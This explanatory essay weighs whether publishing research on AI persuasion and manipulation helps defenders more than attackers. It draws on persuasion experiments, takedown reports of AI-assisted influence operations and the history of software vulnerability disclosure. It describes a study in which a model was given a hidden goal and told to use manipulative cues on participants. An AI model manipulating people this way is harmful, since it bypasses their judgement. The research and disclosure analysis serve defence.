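# Does publishing research on AI manipulation help defenders more than attackers?

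## What is published about AI manipulation, and who reads it

People can use AI systems to change what others believe or do, by having them write arguments, hold conversations or run large numbers of social media accounts. Researchers, AI companies and online platforms study how this works and publish much of what they find. A team that shows a chatbot can change people's minds, or uncovers a covert campaign that used one, must decide what to make public. Platforms and governments could use the finding to protect people, but anyone planning their own campaign could read it too.

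In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran experiments, with nearly 19,000 text conversations, in which AI systems competed against skilled people to change participants' minds. They published the data behind their results, their analysis code and the exact instructions they gave the AI. They also published 24 of the conversations as examples but withheld the rest. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that supported the work, does not share such transcripts with outsiders. The transcripts often contain personal data, and those marked with how far each person's view moved could help someone train an AI to persuade.

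### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion changes what someone believes or does by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation deceives them or bypasses their judgement. A campaigner who quotes a hospital's waiting times is persuading, but one who invents the figures is manipulating, and so is one who tells no lies but exploits a lonely person's wish for company. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes a similar distinction and notes how easily people conflate the two. Manipulation is also often covert, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the most dangerous kinds as those that leave people unaware of how or why their judgement is shifting.

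Papers differ in how they use "persuasion" and "manipulation". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) and *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) both use "persuasion" to include manipulation, and call giving honest reasons "rational persuasion".

Much of the published evidence concerns persuasion in the narrow sense, or does not separate persuasion from manipulation. This is partly because researchers cannot justify doing real harm to participants, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, which limits how far anyone can test manipulation on people. It is also because of what the experiments measure. Participants typically rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with the AI, and rate the statement again. A change in the rating shows that participants changed their minds,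 but not whether good reasons or tricks changed them. Even when they told a model to manipulate, Akbulut and colleagues called their outcome "persuasive efficacy", because participants may have responded to both honest and manipulative cues.

Readers nevertheless take these results as warnings about manipulation, with some reason. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both persuaded them about equally. An AI that persuades people by supplying many facts could presumably also do so by supplying many falsehoods. Regulators encourage the same reading. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models commit to assessing. Developers respond with a mixture of tests that they report together under the heading of persuasion.

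A persuasion score may be a poor measure of manipulation. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen AI models. Across the eight tests reliable enough to compare, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Rankings from the tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another. Rankings from the manipulation tests agreed neither with those nor with one another, partly because the more capable models often refused the manipulative tasks. The pattern is tentative because only three of the tests compared were about manipulation, but it suggests that a high persuasion score is a reason to test a model for manipulation and not a substitute for doing so.

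### Five kinds of publication

Studies of persuasive effect measure how far AI systems move people's views. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, AI shifted views on British policy questions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. Such studies can easily double as advice for anyone who wants to persuade. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues to find out whether conversational AI's persuasiveness comes from model size, tailoring to the listener, extra training or the choice of rhetorical strategy.

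Demonstrations show a particular technique in use. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, gave a model a hidden goal and told it to use specified manipulative cues in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The nine studies had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and the model changed some of their beliefs and behaviour. The team also released its testing materials so that other developers could run the same checks. The paper is therefore a measurement and a release of materials as well as a demonstration.

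A takedown report is a published account of an influence operation that a company or agency found and disrupted. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shift a public's opinions or behaviour. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains several such accounts. In one, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites, filled with articles by its Claude models, to a French advertising agency. Takedown reports often include indicators, which are details such as domains or account names that help others recognise the operation. In this case, Anthropic printed a sample of the site addresses with their matching X accounts and made the full list available separately.

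Other publications offer ways to detect manipulation or defend against it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, for example, describes an interface for exposing the manipulative tactics of language models.

Finally, researchers release code, data or whole models. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe Grover, a language model that a University of Washington team built to generate fake news because it thought defenders should study what a malicious actor might do. The team published its code and dataset with the research. At first, researchers had to request the weights for the larger versions, which are the learned numbers the model needs to run. Some months later, the team released those weights to everyone.

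### Attackers and defenders

Here, an attacker is anyone who would use a finding to manipulate people, and a defender is anyone who would use it to prevent or limit manipulation.

Some attackers are state agencies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user's work reports implied an operation with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts across scores of platforms. Other attackers are firms for hire. According to Anthropic, the French agency behind the 70 news sites changed its political stance to suit whoever was paying. A company in Istanbul sold access to a platform that ran about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysia. The two types overlap. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces one campaign to a probable social media team at a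 private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

Party activists are a harder case, because most of what they do is legitimate. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. A campaign becomes an attacker only when it hides who is speaking or makes up what it says. Lone operators have the fewest resources and perhaps the most to gain from help. Anthropic's clearest example comes from hacking, where an activist with stolen access keys kept up a campaign against several victims that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

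The defenders are platforms, AI companies, governments, researchers, journalists and the public. They see different parts of an operation. An AI company can watch someone draft the articles, while a social media platform sees the accounts that post them, so each may have evidence the other lacks. OpenAI began one of its investigations after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic began one after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Some attackers also claim to be defenders, as the Istanbul company did when it presented its platform as a tool for countering disinformation.

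What the two sides could take from a publication depends on its kind:

| Kind of publication | An attacker could take | A defender could take |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of persuasive effect | Which models, instructions and styles of argument move people most | An estimate of the danger, and a reason to test models before release |
| Demonstration of a technique | A method to copy, with some evidence that it works | Warning signs to look for, and a test to repeat on other models |
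| Takedown report | Tactics to imitate, and the mistakes that gave others away | Indicators to search for, and a picture of current tactics |
| Detection or defence method | Something to practise against until the output slips through | The method itself |
| Code, data or model | A working tool without the cost of building it | Material for studying attacks and training detectors |

These gains also depend on what the reader can already do. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a new scientific insight matters most to capable actors who could not quite have reached it alone. They add that code matters more to less capable actors, since experts could rebuild it from the paper, and that trained weights matter most to those who cannot afford the training. By this reasoning, a lone operator gains more from a finished tool than a state agency does. The same holds for defenders. A journalist with no engineers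 can look up the domain names on a published list but cannot do much with a dataset.

### The Breakout Scale

Takedown reports usually need some way to express how serious an operation was, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sets out six categories, according to how far an operation has spread:

- Category One: it stays within one community on one platform. OpenAI gave this rating to the Chinese-origin activity in its June 2026 report, most of which drew little or no visible engagement.
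- Category Two: it reaches either one community on several platforms or several communities on one platform. The French agency's network is an example. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found no sign of spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts.
- Category Three: it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- Category Four: it leaves social media and mainstream media amplify it. Anthropic put a Russian operation in the Central African Republic here, because a radio station broadcast its content daily and local news outlets carried it.
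- Category Five: celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
- Category Six: it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

An investigator can apply the Breakout Scale while an operation is still running, because it relies on what outsiders can observe. But it measures spread, not effect. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that analysts can use it without measuring whether the people targeted changed their behaviour. OpenAI placed one operation at the low end of Category Four because Argentinian news sites had run some of its articles, although its typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions. A low rating does not show that an operation was harmless by nature, since investigators may have stopped it early.

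*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* also notes that the scale suits operations that seek a mass audience but fits badly when the aim is to build relationships or become part of a community. An operation that held long private conversations with a few hundred voters could stay in a low category, even though it would resemble the persuasion experiments more closely than a network of fake news sites does.

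### What "helps defenders more" compares

Neither points on an opinion scale nor a Breakout category is a measure of harm, and harm is what the question in the title is about. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether disclosing research will, on balance, promote or reduce its misuse, and they call this the security value of disclosure. For a publication it comes to a subtraction:

security value = expected harm without publication − expected harm with publication

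Publishing research on AI manipulation helps defenders more than attackers when it prevents more harm than it adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operations using a certain trick would do 100 units of harm next year if nobody published it. Publication attracts imitators, who add 30 units, but it also lets platforms block operations that would have done 50. Expected harm falls to 80, so publication has a security value of 20, even though some attackers used the paper.

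Evidence that an attacker used a published finding does not settle whether publishing it helped defenders more than attackers. Neither does evidence that more defenders than attackers read it, since a single capable attacker might do more damage than a hundred readers prevent. The effect of publication also has to be compared with what would have happened without it, because some attackers may have known the technique anyway. A paper published with its transcripts can also have a different security value from the same paper published without them.

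The comparison covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open research. One is scientific progress, which in this field includes the hope, mentioned by Simon, that persuasive AI could draw people away from harmful conspiracy theories or help them stop smoking. Another is accountability, since outsiders can hardly judge the ethics and safety of a laboratory's projects without knowing what they are. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that such benefits might justify publishing even when it harms security on balance, and they offer their framework as one input to a decision. Open research also helps others replicate results. Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded from their tests every method whose inventors had not released the code, because they could not have checked a rebuilt version against the original.

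## How to weigh a finding's use to attackers against its use to defenders

Nobody can observe a publication's security value beforehand, so Shevlane and Dafoe break it into factors that a research team can try to estimate. They wrote about AI research in general, so a made-up example helps apply their factors to manipulation. Suppose a team must decide whether to publish its finding that a chatbot changes more minds if it first asks people what worries them and later repeats their own words back to them.

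### What attackers gain

Publication adds little harm if attackers would have had the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. For example, a firm that runs thousands of chatbot conversations and keeps whatever wording works might discover the worries trick without reading any research. Other attackers could then learn it from that firm, so the added harm also depends on how freely attackers share what they know.

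Publication also adds little harm if attackers cannot use what they read. Their absorption capacity, meaning their ability to notice, understand and apply a published finding, depends both on the attackers, some of whom never look at research, and on what the publication includes. A paper that prints the chatbot's exact instructions gives an attacker nearly everything needed to copy the trick, while one that reports only the average effect leaves the attacker to write and test the instructions.

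Even with the instructions, an attacker needs accounts, money and an audience. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares such requirements to puzzle pieces. The pieces that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous to publish, but any piece is less hazardous while many others are missing. An operation whose posts nobody reads would gain little from better wording. The French agency behind the 70 fake news sites may have had this problem.

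Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, but some knowledge helps only attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which does not help anyone build a better bunker.

### Why attackers of middling ability gain most

An attacker gains from a publication only if they lacked the knowledge and can apply it. These conditions tend to conflict, because the skill needed to apply a finding is often the skill needed to discover it. To use invented numbers, a novice might have a 95% chance of not knowing the worries trick but only a 5% chance of being able to use it. Multiplying the two gives about a 5% chance that publication makes a difference. A state agency might have the opposite figures, which give the same result. A small firm with a 70% chance of meeting each condition would have a 49% chance of gaining from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe call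 this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

Which attackers gain depends on what the team releases, because insights, code and model weights each help a different group. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had an insight, even very capable attackers gain from reading it. If the team releases software that anyone can run, people with hardly any skill gain too.

Whether to publish a finding depends partly on who the likely attackers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that researchers can share easily discovered information widely when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers probably have it already. Publishing the same information can be risky when there are many unsophisticated attackers, because many of them would never have found it alone. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A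 state agency may employ people who could do the research themselves, but an activist or a small agency may not be able to do it.

### What defenders gain

How much a finding helps defenders, like how much it helps attackers, depends on whether they already know it and whether they can use it. A large platform with its own researchers may already know the finding, while a journalist may neither know it nor be able to apply it. Publication can also simply warn defenders of a danger, which is useful if they weren't already aware of it. A warning is most useful when it reveals one of a system's many hidden weaknesses, and adds little when there is a single obvious way to misuse a technology. A paper showing that chatbots can persuade people would now alert few defenders, but a paper about an overlooked trick might alert more.

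Warnings about a threat can also draw attackers' attention to it. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

Defenders gain more if publication draws people and money to the search for a solution. Withholding research can prevent this. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin did not release its genetic sequence, because they had found that existing antitoxins did not work against it. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely restricted the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, their results contradicted the finding about antitoxins, so secrecy had also delayed the discovery that the threat was smaller than it seemed.

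However, a paper on the worries trick might inspire more papers on tricks than on protection against them. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that attacks are easier to publish than defences, because an attack paper needs to show only one surprising failure. A defence paper has to show that a method withstands attacks, and a later attack can overturn that result.

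There also has to be an effective solution for defenders to use. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the weakness is built into the system or could be removed by a fairly superficial change, and whether defenders can detect an attack and then stop it. The weakness behind the worries trick would be hard to remove, because the trick exploits how much people like being listened to, and nobody would want to change that.

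Finally, the solution has to reach the people it should protect. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant new locks for every affected building. With chatbot manipulation, how hard this is depends on who provides the protection. An AI company could train its own chatbot not to use the worries trick and so protect all its users at once. That wouldn't stop attackers who run a model on their own computers, and teaching the public to recognise the trick would mean reaching people one by one.

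### Earlier models from computer security and counterterrorism

Shevlane and Dafoe drew on two earlier attempts to work out when disclosure helps security. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, starts from two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer security experts say "there is no security through obscurity", while the military has traditionally warned that "loose lips sink ships".

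Swire asked separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the four combinations. Openness is best when disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, as supporters of open-source software assume. Secrecy is best when disclosure helps attackers a lot and defenders little, which is typical of military defences. Disclosure may also help both sides a lot, which Swire calls the information sharing case, or help neither side much, as with facts already in the public domain.

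Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), explains why secrecy protects computers less well than military bases. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but later intruders will hear about it and walk around it. Secrecy therefore gives good protection against a first attack but poor protection against repeated ones, and hackers can easily attack the same software many times.

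Manipulation has features of both. When a platform removes an operator's accounts, the operator can open new ones and see which survive, so keeping the platform's rules secret gives only temporary protection. But each person who talks to the operator's chatbot may be seeing the tactic for the first time. Swire's reasoning suggests that disclosure is most useful when there are many defenders and nobody can reach them privately or order them to protect themselves. The public fits that description well, although disclosure helps only if a warning protects people.

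Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, asked when a government should release information that terrorists might use. In their simplest model, publishing a weakness makes terrorists more likely to know of it but makes an attack less likely to succeed, because more people work on the defence. Whether publication reduces the overall risk can therefore depend on how likely terrorists were to know of the weakness already. As an invented example, suppose publication ensures that they know and cuts an attack's chance of success from 50% to 30%. If there was already an 80% chance that they knew, the overall risk falls from 40% to 30%. If there was only a 20% chance, it rises from 10% to 30%.

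Shapiro and Siegel found that when both sides could use information to look for new weaknesses, the outcome depends on which side searches better. They thought governments usually had the advantage, because academics and outside experts could help them search, while terrorist groups had few analysts. Defenders against manipulation cannot assume they have the same advantage, because some influence operations employ hundreds of people and can test their methods on the public every day.

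Sharing only with trusted experts would avoid some of the risk, but the government has to know which experts to ask and what information they need. Shapiro and Siegel describe how outside researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to discover that terrorists could have evaded an American border control system by making their prints harder to read. The researchers also found that taking more fingerprints from people with poor prints would improve the system even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked. The system's managers had never considered this kind of evasion, so they had not passed the information to anyone with the right expertise.

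The people who decide whether to release a finding also have their own interests. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials and industry staff, and 53% thought a political backlash was very likely if they released information about a weakness and someone then attacked it. Such officials have a reason to keep too much secret. Academic researchers have the opposite incentive because universities seldom give tenure for papers that researchers withhold, as Lewis and colleagues note.

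### A formula for the security value

Shevlane and Dafoe set out their framework in words. A simple formula can combine the same factors:

V = H[(1 − qD) · aD · s · r − (1 − qA) · aA · u]

V is the security value and H is the harm expected without publication. The part before the minus sign is the harm that publication prevents, and the part after it is the harm that publication adds, both as shares of H. The table explains the other symbols and gives invented values for two cases: a flaw in a widely used program and a finding about how AI persuades people.

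| Symbol | Meaning | Software flaw | Persuasion finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| qD | Chance that defenders have the knowledge anyway | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| aD | Chance that defenders can absorb and apply it | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| s | Chance that a solution works | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| r | Share of people the solution reaches | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| qA | Chance that attackers have the knowledge anyway | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| aA | Chance that attackers can absorb and apply it | 0.5 | 0.3 |
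| u | Share by which harm grows if attackers apply it | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Publication draws resources to the problem. This counts as an increase in s, because having more people work on a solution makes it more likely that one will work.

Publishing the software flaw prevents 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.547 of the expected harm and adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the security value is about +0.40H, a net reduction in harm of about 40%. Publishing the persuasion finding prevents 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 and adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018, so the security value is +0.009H, a net reduction of less than 1%.

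The persuasion finding's security value is close to zero mainly because s and r are low. Attackers gain little from the finding and defenders gain hardly more, so a small change in the assumptions can reverse the answer. If u is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the added harm rises to 0.027 and the security value falls to zero, and if u is above 0.3, the value is negative. Lowering s from 0.3 to 0.2 also brings the security value to zero. In the software case, u would have to exceed about 2.2 before publication did more harm than good, meaning that attackers who applied the finding would have to more than triple the harm. Rough guesses are enough to settle a case like that, but a team with a persuasion finding would need to know u and s much more precisely than it probably can.

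The formula uses the same q and a for all attackers, although the Goldilocks zone implies that a careful estimate would treat novices, firms and state agencies separately and add up the results. It has no term for time, so it leaves out the harm done by attackers who act before a solution is ready. It also treats prevention and added harm as independent, but a working solution would stop some of the new attackers too. Allowing for this raises the software result to about +0.48H and barely changes the persuasion result.

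### If someone else will publish anyway

Researchers sometimes argue that withholding a finding is pointless because another team will soon publish it. The argument came up in 2019, after OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, describe a dinner at which AI researchers and others acted as the review panel of an imaginary company. One point raised there was that not publishing might delay similar research by only a few months or years.

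Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers should not consider whether their own publication would make much difference given what others will publish. Instead, they should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose that fifty teams each hold one part of a technique, and each publishes because it reasons that its own part hardly matters when the others will publish theirs. The whole technique then becomes public, although no team judged that it should. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, a 2019 paper, also argues that a team that abstains can set an example for others, and that major advances are not inevitable.

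A result about group decisions is another reason for a common rule. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who all want the best for everyone and who can each release something alone. If releasing it would be harmful, one person who wrongly thinks otherwise is enough for it to be released. When each of N people has an independent chance p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of their examples, p is about 16%, so the chance of a harmful release is about 50% with four people. With ten, it would be over 80%.

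This result assumes that each team follows only its own judgement. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* points out that a rational team would realise its decision matters only if every other team has stayed silent. Their silence is evidence that publishing is a bad idea, so the team should be more cautious. With such teams, the chance of a harmful release no longer approaches certainty as the number of teams grows. Even so, they would make far fewer mistakes by majority vote, which again favours deciding together.

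One stronger objection to the whole-field rule is that the field may not follow it. If other teams publish regardless, a team that holds back protects nobody. Leibowicz and colleagues surveyed 20 AI researchers and found them split among openness in almost all cases, review before publication, and sharing within trusted groups. They did agree that any restrictions should be the same across the field, but that agreement doesn't establish a common rule. Companies and state agencies that study persuasion for their own purposes might ignore such a rule anyway.

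The rule also has limited historical support. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that past cases do not clearly favour their proposal to discourage people from acting alone in such situations.

Shevlane and Dafoe also go too far when they exclude the related argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature. A rule about what researchers publish from now on cannot withdraw what is already public. If three earlier papers describe the worries trick, attackers can read those, so a fourth has a smaller effect.

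Even without the whole-field rule, the likelihood that someone else will publish a harmful finding is no reason to publish it. Another team's paper would inform defenders as well as attackers. Suppose there is a 90% chance that another team will publish the same finding at about the same time and in the same form. The first team's decision then matters only in the remaining 10% of cases, so it changes expected harm by a tenth of V. If V is negative, publishing does less expected harm than it otherwise would, but its expected value is still negative.

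The answer can change if the other team would publish later or in a different form. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point out that a delay may still make a substantial difference if it gives defenders time to prepare. Leibowicz and colleagues suggest asking what a delay would allow. A few months might be enough for an AI company to retrain its chatbot against the worries trick, but the delay achieves nothing if nobody uses it to prepare. The team may also have a case for publishing first if it would include defensive advice and leave out the exact instructions, while a rival would print everything.

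### The verdict on AI research

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit ordinary social life, which is much harder to repair than a program. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The trick worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that a software update can't replace. Warning the public about fakes can also do harm, since people may start to distrust true information.

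Their next reason is that detecting AI activity may not solve the problem. Attackers can adjust their systems until a detector no longer catches them. The researchers who built Grover, a fake news generator, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. A detector that works may also be impractical. For example, catching imitated voices could require monitoring private calls, and would sometimes flag genuine ones.

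Shevlane and Dafoe add that in some cases the main defenders are large technology companies, which are the most likely to have made the discovery themselves, in which case they learn little from publication. This applies less to manipulation, where the defenders also include journalists, small platforms and the public, who don't have comparable research staff.

They also advise researchers to judge a line of research as a whole rather than by one paper's weaknesses. Some people dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to direct, but later models soon began to overcome that limitation. Similarly, a persuasion technique that works only weakly today might still deserve caution if others could easily improve it.

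All of this rests on argument and examples. Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary, and they did not measure how often attackers or defenders used published research. Their conclusion is about AI research in general, so it does not settle whether a particular finding about manipulation would do more harm than good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists many open questions about how to give defenders the advantage, and it warns that even well-intentioned defensive research may add to the risks.

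## What software vulnerability disclosure can and cannot teach

Computer security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish dangerous findings, and they have some data on what happened after publication. Most of these findings are vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make a program do something its makers did not intend, such as reveal a password.

### From secrecy to deadlines

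Until the 1990s, people who found a flaw usually told only the software's maker. The CERT Coordination Center, which the US Defense Department funded from 1988 after a self-spreading program disabled thousands of computers, also passed reports to makers and withheld the details until there was a fix. Customers did not know they were at risk, so makers had little reason to fix flaws quickly.

Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, which meant publishing everything about a flaw at once, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993. They argued that users could then protect themselves and that embarrassment would force software makers to act. But attackers could read the list too. In a 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp of Microsoft blamed published attack instructions for a run of damaging worms.

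Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after a fix or a deadline. Google's researchers adopted deadlines after more than a decade of letting software makers decide when to publish, during which many fixes took over six months and makers left some flaws unfixed (Google Project Zero, 2019). Project Zero, the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now sets the date itself because attackers regularly find the same flaws and a secret flaw may already be in use.

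### One disclosure, step by step

Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a maker has 90 days to release a fix, and the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix appears. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of the team's reports, gives the dates for a flaw in VirtualBox, an Oracle program that runs one operating system inside another:

1. On 10 August 2026, Project Zero reported the flaw to Oracle. The 90 days would end on 8 November.
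2. Within a week, Project Zero was due to announce that it had reported a flaw in VirtualBox. Such an announcement gives the date of the report and the deadline but no technical details.
3. On 15 September, day 36, Oracle released a fix, and the first known user had it the same day.
4. On 15 October, 30 days after the fix, the technical details were due to become public.

The 90-day deadline was already in use by early 2015, and the 30-day wait after a fix dates from 2021. The main recent change is the early announcement in step 2, which Project Zero began as a trial in July 2025 and was still running in November 2026. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, wanted to shorten what he calls the "upstream patch gap", the time between one company fixing a component and other companies passing the fix on to their users. Lin, Hassan and Adams studied flaws that affected several makers' products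 and found a median of 35 days between the first fix and the last.

A maker that expects to miss the 90-day deadline by no more than 14 days can ask for a grace period. Samsung, for example, fixed a flaw in one of its graphics processors 94 days after the report. If no fix is expected in that time, Project Zero publishes on day 90. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. On 3 November 2026 the list showed six unfixed flaws past their deadline, five of them in Android or Google's own Pixel phones.

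Software makers usually fix flaws before the disclosure deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline and published 95 of them without a fix, so makers fixed 95.5% in time. One maker responded 40% faster over seven years, and another began releasing security updates twice as often.

Project Zero also argues that publishing the few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers, because turning one of its reports into a working attack takes a lot of further work, and anyone able to do that work could usually build a similar attack without the report. On this view, very few attackers are skilled enough to use a report but not to manage without one. In Shevlane and Dafoe's account, these attackers of middling ability gain most from publication.

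### Whether disclosure speeds up fixes or attracts attacks

Project Zero's figures cannot show how software makers would have acted without a deadline. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tried to isolate the effect of publicity by comparing how quickly makers released fixes for public and non-public flaws. Their records came from CERT and from SecurityFocus, a security information company. At any given moment, a maker that had not yet fixed a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release the fix if the flaw was public.

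The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) casts some doubt on this. It reanalyzed the researchers' released data from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, software makers fixed publicly disclosed flaws more slowly than privately disclosed ones, perhaps because researchers tended to report the most serious flaws privately. After adjusting for severity and other differences, the post concluded that fixes took about 35% longer when disclosure was private.

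That conclusion appears to rest on a misreading of the model. The model estimates the rate at which fixes arrive, so a positive overall effect of private disclosure means that fixes came sooner, not later. The model also fitted the data poorly. The reanalysis therefore does not support the claim that publicity speeds up fixes, and may count against it.

Disclosure also seems to attract some attacks. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) found that attacks became more frequent after disclosure and then declined over time. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that releasing a fix for a flaw that was not yet public caused a spike in attacks. A fix can reveal a flaw because attackers can compare the old program with the new one. Google Project Zero publishes details soon after a fix partly because attackers work them out anyway,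 while few defenders have the resources to do the same analysis.

In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, Ransbotham and Mitra (2011) analysed security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. When a flaw became public immediately, attacks spread sooner and reached slightly more of the potential targets, but their total volume was slightly lower.

The harm from early attacks depends on how quickly users install fixes. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 15 months of data. For about nine months, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders fixed them, and defenders were ahead for the other six. The timing of published attack code could shift the advantage to either side.

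None of these studies assigned flaws to disclosure or secrecy at random, so differences between the flaws may explain part of the results. The studies by Arora, Ransbotham and their colleagues also describe the software industry of the 2000s. Even so, they provide evidence that argument alone cannot, because they measured both fixes and attacks.

### How AI is straining the system

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the year's count of new software flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November 2026. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so with the total doubled, about twice as many flaws are exploited.

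Software flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. VulnCheck also reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI had found, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so fewer than one in twenty had been fixed. A deadline can make a slow company hurry, but it cannot give a small group of maintainers time to handle thousands of reports. If researchers published all of those flaws on day 90, many would have no fix.

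AI may also weaken Project Zero's argument that unfixed flaws are of little use to attackers. That argument depends on attacks being hard to build. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) mentions that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws by itself in almost every piece of software the company tried. With help from such a model, many more attackers could turn a published report into a working attack.

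Published ways of recognising an attacker may lose their value faster when attackers use AI. Anthropic says that an espionage group used AI to rebuild tools that defenders had detected. If rebuilding takes little effort, a description of the old tools protects people for a shorter time.

### Two decisions about weaknesses in cryptography

Two disclosures in 2026 show that the right amount to publish about a weakness can depend on who is exposed to it. In both cases, AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, but the companies involved made nearly opposite choices about how much to publish.

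The July disclosure was about HAWK, a method for signing digital messages so that recipients can check who sent them. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took about 60 hours to find an attack that roughly halved HAWK's key strength. The designers had provided the smallest version as a challenge for code-breakers, and the attack cut the expected work of recovering one of its keys from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions intended for real use remained impractical to attack.

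Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July, with a full paper and working code. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they had confirmed the attack and concluded that simple fixes, such as doubling the scheme's parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive.

Publishing everything was an easy choice because nobody was using HAWK. An attacker who read the paper had no one to attack, so the added harm in the weighing formula was close to zero. The people choosing the standard, meanwhile, learned of a serious weakness before anyone relied on it. As Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, anyone could also check the finding by running the code to see whether it recovered keys.

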